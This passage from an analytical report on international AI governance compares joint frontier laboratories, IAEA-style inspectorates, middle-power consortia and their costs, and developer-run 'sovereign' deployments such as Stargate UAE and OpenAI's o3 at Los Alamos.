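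The strength of a partner's threat to withdraw depends on what it would take with it. The Netherlands and Taiwan have companies that the chip supply chain cannot do without. A member that had contributed only money and used the model through an API would leave with nothing. The Manhattan Project is also a discouraging precedent. Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists, had no say in decisions, and could not get the bomb from the United States after the war. Belfield replies that his proposed partnership would be public and would settle the terms of access before anyone paid, which the wartime allies had not managed to do.

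Brundage tries to separate where the model is hosted from who controls it. The public and governments would help write the rules for its behaviour, and the riskiest decisions would need approval from more people. Some of these decisions might go to citizens chosen by lot, so that a country with its own secret project could not use its vote to hold the others back. He leaves open how companies would earn money from the results and concedes that a badly designed project could concentrate power dangerously. States outside the project would initially get little from either plan. Brundage wants a serious promise to share benefits with them, and Belfield says their bargaining power needs more research.

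### Inspectors instead of a joint laboratory

Some critics would replace the laboratory with an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. They think AI safety lacks enforcement more than research. A new laboratory would not stop other developers, they argue, and unless those developers halted, it would probably trail the leading companies by two or three generations. A merger of all the leading companies combined with a pause might work, but they consider it unrealistic. They want governments to agree now on red lines, meaning abilities that no developer may build, and then set up a body to verify compliance. The EU followed this order with its AI Act, which it passed before settling every technical threshold.

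Two proposals show what inspectors might enforce. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which any developer above a set threshold of computing power would have to accept audits of its models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further, proposing to halt dangerous advances while people keep using today's safe applications.

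Supporters of a joint facility reply that it needs inspectors too. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a system in which only countries that commit to safe practices may import large numbers of chips, and the inspectorate supervises the release of models from the shared facility. Lilienthal's panel would have added that one international plant is easier to watch than many national ones. That argument is weaker for AI at present. Belfield himself notes that frontier training takes huge, visible data centres and that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, so inspectors would have a manageable number of places to visit.

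An inspectorate also doesn't solve the main problem for a state that wants to use a frontier model, which is getting access to one. It can make every developer safer without requiring any of them to serve a foreign hospital or ministry. Belfield would want his inspectorate to promote access and the sharing of benefits as well, but someone would still have to supply a model.

The critics have the stronger case on politics, because a government can more easily admit inspectors than hand over its best technology. At the India AI Impact Summit, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called for some form of international oversight. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he always dreamed that scientists would take the final steps towards AGI together, in something like CERN.

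Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed building frontier models with the other, and both have discussed AI's dangers in terms of limits. China's premier, Li Qiang, has called for a red line in AI development that nobody may cross. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing the National Security Agency to define a threshold for dangerous cyber abilities. The agency will classify the threshold and share it with developers. Later that month, the Commerce Department issued its directive on the two Anthropic models, which also applied to allies, the countries that Belfield would include.

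## The case for a consortium of middle powers

If the United States will not share control of the best models, other states could try to build one without it. No middle power can pay for this alone, so several analysts want a group of them to pool money, chips and researchers, train a frontier model together and keep its weights on members' territory. Some members would still use a model hosted in another country, but they would own part of it and would not need an American licence to run it.

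### Dependency or weakness

The argument appears at length in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025. Its 29 signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They call the prospective members "bridge powers", meaning countries that have strong researchers, data and computing capacity but are too small to stay at the frontier alone.

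The signatories think such a country has to choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese models, it becomes dependent on the state that produces them, which could copy sensitive data, slow the service or cut it off, keep the strongest abilities for itself and demand worse terms of trade. Every product that runs on the model would also carry the developer's values. If the country limits its use of foreign AI to avoid this, it falls behind others in productivity, science and military power, and the gap widens as AI speeds up AI research. A footnote adds a worse possibility, that AI replaces so much labour that a country without frontier models cannot take part in some industries at any price.

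The Blueprint then compares four strategies.

| Strategy | Competitive with the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Partly: several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | No | Yes, though the dependence continues |
| Adopt open-weight models | No: more than six months behind | Partly | Yes |
| Back a national champion | Partly: behind the frontier, with scattered efforts | Partly: it may need foreign owners | No: each country pays for its own infrastructure |
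| Join a multinational partnership | Yes | Yes | Yes: members share the costs |

The table's last row, which gives the Blueprint's own partnership full marks, makes the claim that needs proof. The table adapts one that *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) presented three months earlier. That version has no row for the paper's own proposal, but it has one for research consortia, including the "CERN for AI" plans, and rates them uncompetitive because they have little access to capital and the wrong incentives for making products. The Blueprint drops that row and adds one for its partnership. Its table is also inconsistent with its text on open-weight models, since the text puts some of them only three months behind.

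### What the members would pool

Countries can save money by training one model together, because training costs the same however many people use the model. Inference costs grow with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. The Blueprint cites computing capacity that Europe already has or plans to build, including Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 chips, and five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027.

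The signatories report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, a country other than the United States or China. They hope high salaries and a worthwhile mission could "call home" a large share of them. The count is generous because it includes anyone who left Europe for California decades ago, and citations are a poor guide to who can manage a large training run today. The consortium could use the list to decide whom to approach, but not to estimate how many would come.

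The claim that members would benefit from pooling data is the least contested and probably the least decisive. Most training data is already public. The expensive part is paying experts to label examples and check answers. Members could share that cost and add data from their own companies and public bodies. But the leading American companies already buy expert labelling on a huge scale, so pooling would mainly help the consortium catch up.

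Under the Blueprint, members would try to make up for spending less than the United States by using better methods, with many small research projects and a few large training runs. The Blueprint notes that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less money. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, goes further in its 2024 plan for a "CERN for AI", which proposes three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect, such as systems with mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour.

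Leicht, who argued for importing models, is sceptical of such bets. In *The Moonshot* (2026), written days after the June directive, he points out that the low prices people quote for Chinese models cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it or the computing power for AI agents that now write much of a developer's code. If a better method exists, he expects a developer with more chips and researchers to find it first. That seems likely, although a public project could pursue ideas that a company under commercial pressure would drop.

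The last claim is that the consortium could sell reliability. The signatories believe that high-value industries will not use AI widely until they can control and trust it, and that countries with strong courts and data protection could meet this demand. They do not estimate its size. Evidence from the consumer market is discouraging, since Tan and colleagues report that Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 percent of the market in France, its home country, in mid-2025. However, they credit national champions with some success among business customers, who are the Blueprint's intended market.

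### What it would cost

The Blueprint projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These figures extend past trends, in which the cost of a run grew 2.4-fold a year and the cost of a cluster 1.9-fold. The Blueprint says in a footnote that the figures should be treated with caution, and it cites much higher forecasts, including one of clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

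The cluster estimate already looks too low. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, August 2026 preprint) puts the price of 100,000 chips in a working cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion and reports that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 550,000 current chips. At those prices, Colossus 2 would have cost roughly $17 billion to $28 billion, whereas the Blueprint's trend gives $5.7 billion for the leading cluster of 2026. The cluster the Blueprint projected for 2028 seems to have arrived about two years early.

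The Blueprint's estimate for training runs has held up better. Its figure of $2.8 billion for 2027 falls within the projections Woodward and Rogoyski cite, which are $1 billion to $3 billion per model late that year. But they note that the cost of a run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that rate continued from the Blueprint's 2025 starting point, a leading run in 2028 would cost about $21 billion, three times the Blueprint's estimate for that year.

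Members would also start with very little computing power. The Blueprint uses Epoch AI's data on clusters, which show that in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while China had 231,000 and the United States had 1,079,000. These totals probably leave out many chips, since CFG cites a report that Microsoft alone was aiming for 1.8 million AI chips by the end of 2024. If the gaps in the data are similar across countries, the ratio of about 14 to 1 between the United States and the rest of the G7 is more informative than the totals. The five gigafactories together would have about as many chips in 2027 as Colossus 2 has now.

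Tan and colleagues name ten possible members: Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If ten members split the cost equally, each would pay the following.

| Estimate | Total | Each member's share |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint: leading training run in 2028 | $6.6 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Blueprint: leading cluster in 2028 | $20.6 billion | $2.1 billion |
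| CFG: whole institute for three years | €31.5 billion | €3.2 billion, or about €1 billion a year |
| Leicht: whole project for four years | $500 billion | $50 billion, or $12.5 billion a year |

The Blueprint's two figures overlap, because the cost of a training run includes part of the cost of the hardware. They also leave out most of what a developer spends, including the cost of failed runs, experiments and a successor to every model. The Blueprint says that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment.

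CFG's budget is fuller but dates from 2024. It allots about €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each with two AI chips, plus €5 billion for networking, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, €4.5 billion for staff, €1.5 billion for energy and €1 billion for other operations. This would have given Europe about 400,000 chips by 2026, nearly as many as Colossus 2, though CFG would spread them over up to five campuses and several research programmes.

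Leicht's budget is much larger because it covers catching up with the leading companies and then keeping pace with them.

- Computing takes $275 billion to $300 billion, for about 3 million chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power.
- Political support takes about $80 billion, mostly in electricity subsidies and payments to regions that host data centres. Leicht calls it "effectively a package of bribes".
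- Staff cost about $65 billion, including compensation for the company shares that recruits would give up.
- Buying useful parts of existing companies such as Mistral and Cohere costs $25 billion, and temporary computing capacity another $25 billion.
- Power supply costs about $13 billion, and access to foreign AI agents $3 billion.

Leicht admits that his numbers might be off by a lot, but the largest one passes a rough check. Woodward and Rogoyski put a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion, so 5 to 6 gigawatts would cost up to $240 billion before the premium that Leicht adds for inexperienced builders in a tight market. The estimates for pay are further apart. CFG and Leicht both plan for about 3,000 people, but CFG allows an average of €500,000 a year, while Leicht would pay 150 senior researchers $5 million to $8 million a year. Leicht's figure is more realistic if the consortium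 has to hire from the leading American companies.

The full cost of reaching the frontier together is therefore probably in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Leicht thinks a coalition could raise that much, and compares the sum to special debt packages Germany has taken on before. Smaller members would still struggle to pay an equal share, so an agreement would probably follow CERN and set contributions in proportion to each member's means.

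### Who would hold the weights

Members of a consortium must still solve the problem of keeping weights safe among themselves, and the four plans deal with it in different ways.

| Plan | Who holds the weights | Security | What members get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | The founding members decide | No level set | Guaranteed, cheap access, probably under licence |
| CFG | The institute, for models too dangerous to publish | SL3–4 for sensitive work, SL1–2 for open research | Paid API access to closed models, licences for open ones |
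| Airbus for AI | A company or laboratory in each member state | No level set | Their own copies, to adapt and run locally |
| The Moonshot | Presumably the jointly owned company | "Somewhat secure" data centres, with help from members' security agencies | Access and a share of the company |

Tan and colleagues' proposal would give members the most control. Members would train the base model jointly. Each country's national company, which Tan and colleagues compare to a flag-carrying airline, would then adapt the model to local languages and needs, own the result and run it in local data centres. No other member could easily switch it off. But each country would have to guard its own copy, and a state that cannot do so would be as badly off as under Belfield's plan to license sites in member states.

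CFG is the only one of the four to set security levels, and it would keep dangerous models in one institute. It would begin with SL3 protection for the weights and SL4 checks on staff, because it expects attacks up to the level of routine operations by state services. It accepts that the institute might need SL5 later. The institute would probably need SL5 by its first successful model, because a rival to the best American and Chinese models would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. Member states would fund the institute and be its customers, and governments that wanted its most sensitive research would first have to meet strict cybersecurity standards.

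The Blueprint leaves open whether members would license the model, use it through a central operator, publish it or combine these options. The signatories argue that members with different interests would find it hard to agree on withholding the technology from everyone. This gives members some protection against a general cut-off, but it protects a single small member that has fallen out with the others much less.

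In Leicht's plan, other countries could pay for guaranteed access one level below that of full members, without a vote. Some members would also want secure data centres on their own soil for national-security work. The plan could therefore lead to several copies of a model, although he does not discuss this.

### Whether pooling would be enough

Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed national AI programmes up to mid-2026 and found no state outside the United States and China credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. They rely heavily on an index by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, in which about 70 percent of projects have at least one foreign partner, usually an American one. A state can always build a model as capable as last year's best, because the computing needed for a given level of ability halves roughly every eight months. But the best models keep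 improving, and money alone does not buy the experience of the leading laboratories.

Supporters of a consortium can accept this finding, since they also think that no bridge power can succeed alone. Woodward and Rogoyski even recommend pooled regional capability, as part of a strategy that also includes access guarantees and open-weight models. Pooling answers their point about money fairly well, but their points about experience and foreign hardware apply to ten countries almost as much as to one.

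Leicht proposes getting the experience by hiring people from American companies, who would bring their former employers' methods with them. He describes this as "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage", and thinks it will work less well as companies limit what each employee knows. Recruitment may have become easier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford estimate that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. But the project would at first need to rent coding agents from the companies it is meant to rival, and Anthropic already restricts the use of its best models for developing frontier models.

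The dependence on hardware is harder to escape. All four plans would run on chips that American companies design, and the Blueprint says in a footnote that its European computing plans assume continued access to them. A government that can stop the export of a model can also stop the export of chips. The consortium's supplier could no longer switch off its current model, but could still prevent it from training the next one. The consortium would be better off, because chips already installed would keep running, but it would still be far from independent.

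Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would withhold chip-printing machines and materials that American developers need if Washington blocked its supply of chips. He aims the threat mainly at Nvidia, which depends on those supplies and has influence in Washington. He calls this a highly risky bet because it uses up leverage that could otherwise help members secure access to American models. For a middle power, losing that leverage may matter more than the money, because it would have to weaken its position as a customer before it knew whether the project would work.

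The United States could also try to split the coalition by offering individual members data centres or exemptions from export controls. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, since they depend on American security guarantees. Their absence would remove three of the ten countries on Tan and colleagues' list. Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and have them commit most of their money and infrastructure so that a departing member could not take it back.

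Tan and colleagues would start much smaller, with two laboratories and ten people. This team would build a first product from existing open-weight models in three months, with about $150,000 of computing. They compare the venture to Airbus, which France and Germany founded to compete with American aircraft makers, and which Britain and Spain later joined. They acknowledge that the comparison partly fails, because Airbus sold durable machines to a small number of airlines, many of them close to governments, so its sponsors could help guarantee demand. AI companies serve hundreds of millions of users and replace their products every few months.

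Woodward and Rogoyski offer the European satellite navigation system Galileo as another precedent. Europe paid for it because the United States could deny access to GPS in a crisis. This shows that governments will sometimes pay for a duplicate system when they do not fully trust an ally's promise. But Tan and colleagues recall that budget problems and disagreements among member states delayed Galileo for years. Such a delay would be worse for a frontier model, which would no longer be at the frontier when it arrived, than for a satellite system, which would still be useful.

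Supporters of a consortium disagree about what a partial success would be worth. The Blueprint says that even a failed attempt would leave members with trained people, good datasets and computing centres. Leicht thinks a project that ends up a few months behind has failed, because a second-best model would not protect anyone if the United States withheld its best models, and importing would be cheaper if it did not. The Blueprint concedes much of this by saying that only frontier-competitive models would reduce dependency and weakness. Leicht's view is probably too strict for ordinary government services, which can often use an older model, but it is hard to rebut for cyber defence.

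Leicht estimates that a well-funded project could deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch. But after setting out the plan, he writes that "in the real world, none of this will happen" and returns to recommending access deals.

### What governments have funded

Governments have so far funded computing centres and national projects, but very little joint development of frontier models. Tan and colleagues count more than $18 billion in confirmed public commitments to AI infrastructure across the G7 in 2024 and 2025. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion, including money for four or five gigafactories. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United Arab Emirates has reportedly deployed about $148 billion at home and abroad since early 2024, and that it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for its partnership with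 the United States.

Joint work on models has been far more modest. According to CFG, 16 EU countries planned to train models in their own languages through ALT-EDIC, on a total budget of less than €100 million. That is about a fifth of what the Blueprint estimates for one leading training run in 2025. Leicht complains that the European Commission has repeatedly weakened ambitious ideas, including the gigafactories and a frontier AI initiative.

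A consortium could start with the gigafactories, but only if governments reserved most of the chips for one project. The Commission has promised to open the gigafactories to all companies.

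## The case for developer-run deployments inside the user's country

A state that cannot build a frontier model, alone or with partners, may still be able to have a developer run one on its territory. The developer installs the weights in a local data centre and keeps control of them. Ministries and firms send their queries to that data centre, which is under their own government's jurisdiction. Several American companies sell versions of this, usually labelled "sovereign", a term that can mean anything from local data storage to a machine with no outside connection.

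The word "keys" causes some of the confusion, because such a site has two sets. One set decrypts the model's weights, and the other decrypts the customer's questions, documents and stored answers. A seller who promises customers control of their own keys usually means the second set, which protects their data but gives them no control over the model.

In-country deployments take four main forms. Developers publish few of their contracts, so the table shows what each design implies for an American model, and actual terms may differ.

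| Form | Keys to the weights | Updates | Data that leaves the country | Law that applies | If the link is cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site run by the developer | The developer | The developer, remotely or through its own staff | Billing and security records, and any conversations the developer reviews for misuse | Local law for the building and data, American law for the company and the model | The model answers local users until its permissions expire |
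| Cloud run by a licensed local firm | The developer or the cloud company behind the software | The local firm, after checking what the supplier sends | Technical logs, if the contract allows them | Local law for the operator, American export rules for the technology | The same, if the local firm can manage accounts by itself |
| Disconnected appliance | The vendor seals them into the machine | Staff bring them in on physical media | None over a network | Local law, the vendor's licence and export rules | Nothing changes until a licence runs out or a part fails |
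| Weights carried into a classified network | In practice the government's operators, under an agreement with the developer | Cleared staff carry in each new version | None | The government's own | Nothing changes |

The last column depends heavily on how often the developer requires a machine to renew its permission to run. The developer can set this to every day, every year or never, and the choice determines how long the model keeps working after a cable breaks or a dispute begins.

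### Sites that the developer runs

The best-known offer is OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025. OpenAI (2025) proposed to help governments build secure data centres at home, supply a version of ChatGPT adapted to each country, and raise a national start-up fund with local investors. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, which began in the United States. OpenAI would coordinate this work with the US government, and it aimed for ten projects in the first phase. A stated principle of the programme is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America, so a partner's own site would probably get lower priority than American ones.

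The largest project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. According to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*, the Emirati technology group G42 builds the site, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips. The cluster is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) lists the American conditions for that campus. The Emirates promises "stringent measures" against diversion, which means chips or computing time reaching someone Washington has not approved. The two governments will strengthen know-your-customer checks, which establish who is behind each account. Only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers may use the computing capacity.

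Under these terms, the Emirates provides the land, the power and a local builder for a site whose capacity goes mainly to American companies. An Emirati ministry that wants to use it would have to buy from one of them. *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, published by the promotional site UAE Preferred, describes the cluster as delivering "secure, sovereign and scalable compute to US companies". That is a fair summary of the deal, but "sovereign" is an odd word for capacity that the host country must buy from foreign companies.

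UAE Preferred expected the first 200 megawatts to be online in the third quarter of 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that this phase is almost finished, and quotes an executive at a state-owned AI company saying that work never stopped during the war with Iran. The rest of the campus is much less certain. In late October 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) still called the campus "planned", and said that at full capacity it would use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. Citing Reuters, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Emirates is replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, after Iran named the campus as a target.

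Stargate Norway has changed even more. In July 2025, OpenAI, the cloud company Nscale and the Norwegian investor Aker announced a 230-megawatt site in Narvik that was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reports that OpenAI was to take about half of the capacity but could not agree on terms with Nscale. Microsoft will instead rent more than 30,000 chips there from 2027, and OpenAI will lease capacity from Microsoft under an existing $250 billion contract.

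OpenAI told ITPro that it was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*). That may be true of its computing needs, but the Stargate name seems to have gone, and Norway now has even less influence over which models run in Narvik and whom they serve. According to a photo caption in *Nscale kjøper amerikansk KI-selskap* (Mehammer, 2026), the Narvik site is under construction and due to start operating in 2027. The British project, which also relied on Nscale, has been on hold since April 2026. ITPro cites a Bloomberg report that Google will rent the London capacity OpenAI gave up.

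### Local clouds and disconnected machines

A developer can also license its technology to a local company that runs the service with its own staff. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced such a plan for Germany's public sector. SAP's subsidiary Delos would offer OpenAI's models from German data centres, using Microsoft's cloud software. A local operator can refuse a suspicious update and does not have to let the developer's staff into the building. It still depends on the developer for new versions, and Delos would also depend on Microsoft.

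Many products sold as sovereign clouds have no independent local operator. Amazon, for example, owns its European Sovereign Cloud, which it launched in January 2026 (Sacra, *$100B sovereign AI boom*). In Abu Dhabi, the roles are almost the reverse of those in the German plan. The Center for a New American Security's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the index that Woodward and Rogoyski used, lists Oracle as the operator of the emirate's Sovereign AI Cloud and G42's subsidiary Core42 as the provider of the underlying infrastructure. The cloud is already running and serves government offices and regulated industries whose data must stay in the emirate. It cost $3.54 billion and has more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is less than 1 percent of the number of chips in SpaceX's Colossus 2, but serving government offices takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model.

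Customers who only want their data kept nearby can buy something simpler. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) announced an option for British business customers to keep their data in the United Kingdom, along with an agreement for civil servants at the Ministry of Justice to use ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI expands data residency for enterprise customers*, OpenAI handles approved API customers' requests within the chosen region and does not store questions or answers on its servers. Anthropic sells Claude partly through Amazon's and Google's clouds, so where Claude runs for a foreign customer depends partly on where those companies offer it.

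A disconnected appliance goes further. The vendor delivers a rack of machines to the customer's building, and it works without any outside network. Google began offering its Gemini models on such hardware in 2025. Sacra reports that Microsoft ships disconnected versions of its Azure Local and Foundry Local products for governments. Foundry Local began as a way to run small open-weight models on a customer's own devices, so buyers should check which model they are getting. A closed frontier model is harder to supply this way, because the vendor has to leave the model weights, its most valuable asset, in the customer's building and rely on the hardware to keep them encrypted.

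Disconnection also has practical drawbacks. The customer has to buy enough chips for its busiest hour and leave many of them idle at night, whereas a shared cloud can give that capacity to other customers. The vendor cannot monitor for misuse remotely, and the model becomes outdated between updates. Intelligence agencies and armed forces may accept these drawbacks, but for most hospitals and tax offices they outweigh the benefits.

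### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

The clearest case of a developer allowing its model weights onto a government's own computer is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. Its supercomputer, Venado, has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes an early plan for OpenAI and Microsoft to install o1 or a related reasoning model on it. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, by then on a classified network, was running the newer o3. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the machine. Their work includes studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats.

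The laboratory did not explain how the weights got there. The blog post *classified frontier* (2026) reports that people carried them in on drives in cases because the network has no outside connection. The report is plausible, though the post is a weak source for the details. Carrying a drive avoids exposing the weights to an online attacker, but every trip creates another copy that someone has to guard and account for.

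This arrangement comes close to a licensed copy. Once o3 is on Venado, OpenAI cannot switch it off over a network, so OpenAI's control depends on the agreement and on the laboratory's staff. OpenAI could accept this because a nuclear-weapons laboratory already has armed guards, cleared personnel and experience with foreign spies, and because both parties answer to the same government. Few other states have such a laboratory, and none of them can offer OpenAI the protection of American courts and security agencies. The Los Alamos deployment shows that a frontier developer will install weights on a machine it does not run, but it is much weaker evidence that one would do so for a foreign ministry.

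### Why a state would want the model at home

OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* argues that most governments need to adapt the best available AI to their own languages, laws and customs, not build their own. Woodward and Rogoyski are far more worried about dependence on the United States, but they partly agree. They think small and middle powers could gain control over inference, deployment and data.

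The most persuasive reason to host the model in the user's country is to keep sensitive data there. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 the Emirati oil company ADNOC announced a partnership with G42 and OpenAI to plan production with OpenAI's models. ADNOC's existing AI system draws on more than 50 years of company data, which a state oil company has obvious reasons to keep in the country. With a local site, such data does not have to pass through foreign cables and data centres. But under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can still order an American company to hand over data it controls that is stored abroad. An independent local operator that alone holds the data keys therefore gives better protection than an American company that promises local storage.

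Faster service is a weaker reason to host models locally than the sales material suggests. The Department of Commerce says that nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the Emirates and could get faster service from there. A signal in a fibre cable travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so it takes 16 milliseconds to cover that distance and 55 milliseconds to cover the roughly 11,000 kilometres from the east coast of the United States to Abu Dhabi. Moving the model closer would therefore save roughly 80 milliseconds on a round trip, or somewhat more because cables do not run straight. A person waiting several seconds for a written answer would not notice the difference, but a live voice service or a machine that must react immediately might benefit.

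The continuity argument for local hosting is stronger in some emergencies than in others. A local site can keep working when an undersea cable fails, and a contract for reserved chips may protect the country when the developer runs short of them elsewhere. But a local site also exposes the service to local dangers. El Colombiano reported that Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain soon after the war with Iran began. A ministry using a model hosted in Ohio would have been safer from the drones, as long as its connection survived.

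Supporters also expect these deployments to bring local jobs and skills. A data centre does train electricians, network engineers and people who adapt software to local needs. It is less likely to train people who understand frontier models, because the developer has to keep most local staff away from the weights. A country would gain more of that expertise from a modest research programme of its own.

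These offers also benefit the developers. Langlais, a critic interviewed in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Stargate plans to sell ‘democratic AI’ to the world*, saw OpenAI's foreign push partly as a response to DeepSeek. He compared it to cloud companies giving customers free credits, "and then you're locked". A national version of ChatGPT, fine-tuned on public records and built into government software, would be expensive to replace even if a better model appeared.

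### How a developer can trust a foreign site

The user state worries that the developer will cut it off, and the developer has to worry that the user state, or someone else at the site, will copy the weights. A foreign spy service normally has to break into a data centre, but the user state may be able to order the landlord, the power company or an employee to let it in. It could also examine any machine it seized for as long as it liked.

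In its May 2025 security terms for partner countries, OpenAI says that no person or organisation will have access to its models or information systems without its direct approval, and that it will continuously oversee everyone who does. It promises "hardware-backed security" and protection against insiders and supply-chain tampering. It also reviews the risks before deploying each new model, because some advanced models may be too dangerous for some places. A partner could therefore pay for a site and never receive the strongest model. The published terms do not name a RAND security level or any other standard that an outsider could check.

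Ordinary security certificates do not fill this gap. OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* cites certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but these cover general information security, not the protection of weights from a capable state. OpenAI has for some time planned more relevant measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* lists several, including trusted computing for AI chips, separation between customers on the same machines, and audits designed for AI. Trusted computing would help most abroad, where the people who run the data center may themselves be the threat.

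Staff are harder to deal with, because at a foreign site much of the government help with vetting that Thiergart and colleagues consider necessary would have to come from the local government, which is also best placed to recruit an insider. A developer can bring in its own cleared staff, but that would take away the local jobs that made the project attractive. Beyond that, it has to rely on deterrence. A state caught stealing one model would presumably not be offered the next, which should restrain a state that values the relationship. This threat would not deter a third country's spies, who would have nothing to lose and might find the new site less well guarded than the developer's main ones.

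American rules have so far focused more on chips than on weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries, and would have made large chip purchases abroad depend on security standards. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May, the same week the president unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus. The American and Emirati governments negotiated the conditions for that campus, so another country cannot assume it would get the same ones. Know-your-customer checks address the risk that a Chinese company might rent the chips through an intermediary, but they do little to stop someone inside the building from copying the weights.

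A model hosted abroad is still subject to American control. The June 2026 directive covered foreign users wherever they were, so it would have applied even to a model running on a ministry's own premises. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that Washington could also attach conditions to chip licences or tighten end-use rules in cloud contracts. A developer may also turn down a friendly government for its own reasons. In its principles for national-security work, OpenAI says that "alliance or partner status is not enough on its own" and that it will also consider democratic government and individual rights.

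### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre that stands in one country but is governed by the law of another. The two states sign an agreement in which the host promises not to enter the premises or seize the data, much as it would with a diplomatic mission. Estonia signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017, so that copies of its most important government records would survive an invasion or a large cyberattack. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies run data centres there under foreign law.

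For AI, this could work in either direction. A user state could rent space in an ally's secure facility and keep its documents and conversation records there under its own law, while the developer ran the model next door. The user state would be better protected from drones and burglars than at home, and would have stronger legal protection than an ordinary foreign customer. Alternatively, a country that wants a data centre could promise the developer's home state that local police and courts would stay out. This would reassure the developer, but the user state would give up much of what it wanted from a local site.

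In both cases, the protection is a promise by the host. The promise makes a seizure unlawful, which matters between states that expect to deal with each other for decades, but it does not stop a determined intelligence service or guarantee the electricity supply. It also does not limit the developer, who can still withdraw the model and leave the embassy with records but no model to process them. Data embassies seem to deserve more attention than they have received, at least as a way for a small state with weak security and a trustworthy ally to protect the information it gives the model.

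### Whether dependence only moves to another layer

CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) raises a broader objection to sovereign AI, concluding that building national data centres to escape American clouds "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". By mid-2026 its index listed 184 projects in 67 countries outside the United States and China, all with government backing and substantial public investment. Of those launched in the first half of the year, 80 percent were for infrastructure. More than three-fifths of all the projects name a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of the total, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

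Brookings describes Japan's Noetra project, for example, as a promising national effort to build models for robots and factories, with 44 investors. But its cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it will remain exposed to American jurisdiction.

The objection is correct but incomplete, because the index counts partners and does not measure how much harm each could do. Installed chips keep running after a cut-off, so a state that moves its dependence from a foreign model to foreign chips may gain several years to find another supplier, and that time could be worth a lot of money. Projects are also moving slightly away from foreign partners. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August 2026, although some of these projects may have partners they did not disclose.

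This reply supports developer-run sites least, because the country remains almost as dependent as before. The weights, the permission to run them and the updates still come from the developer, and the country has also paid for a building and imported chips. It gains protection for its data, some insurance against technical failures, and a valuable site that it can threaten to close. These gains are worthwhile, but a government that buys such a site mainly to escape American control will probably be disappointed.

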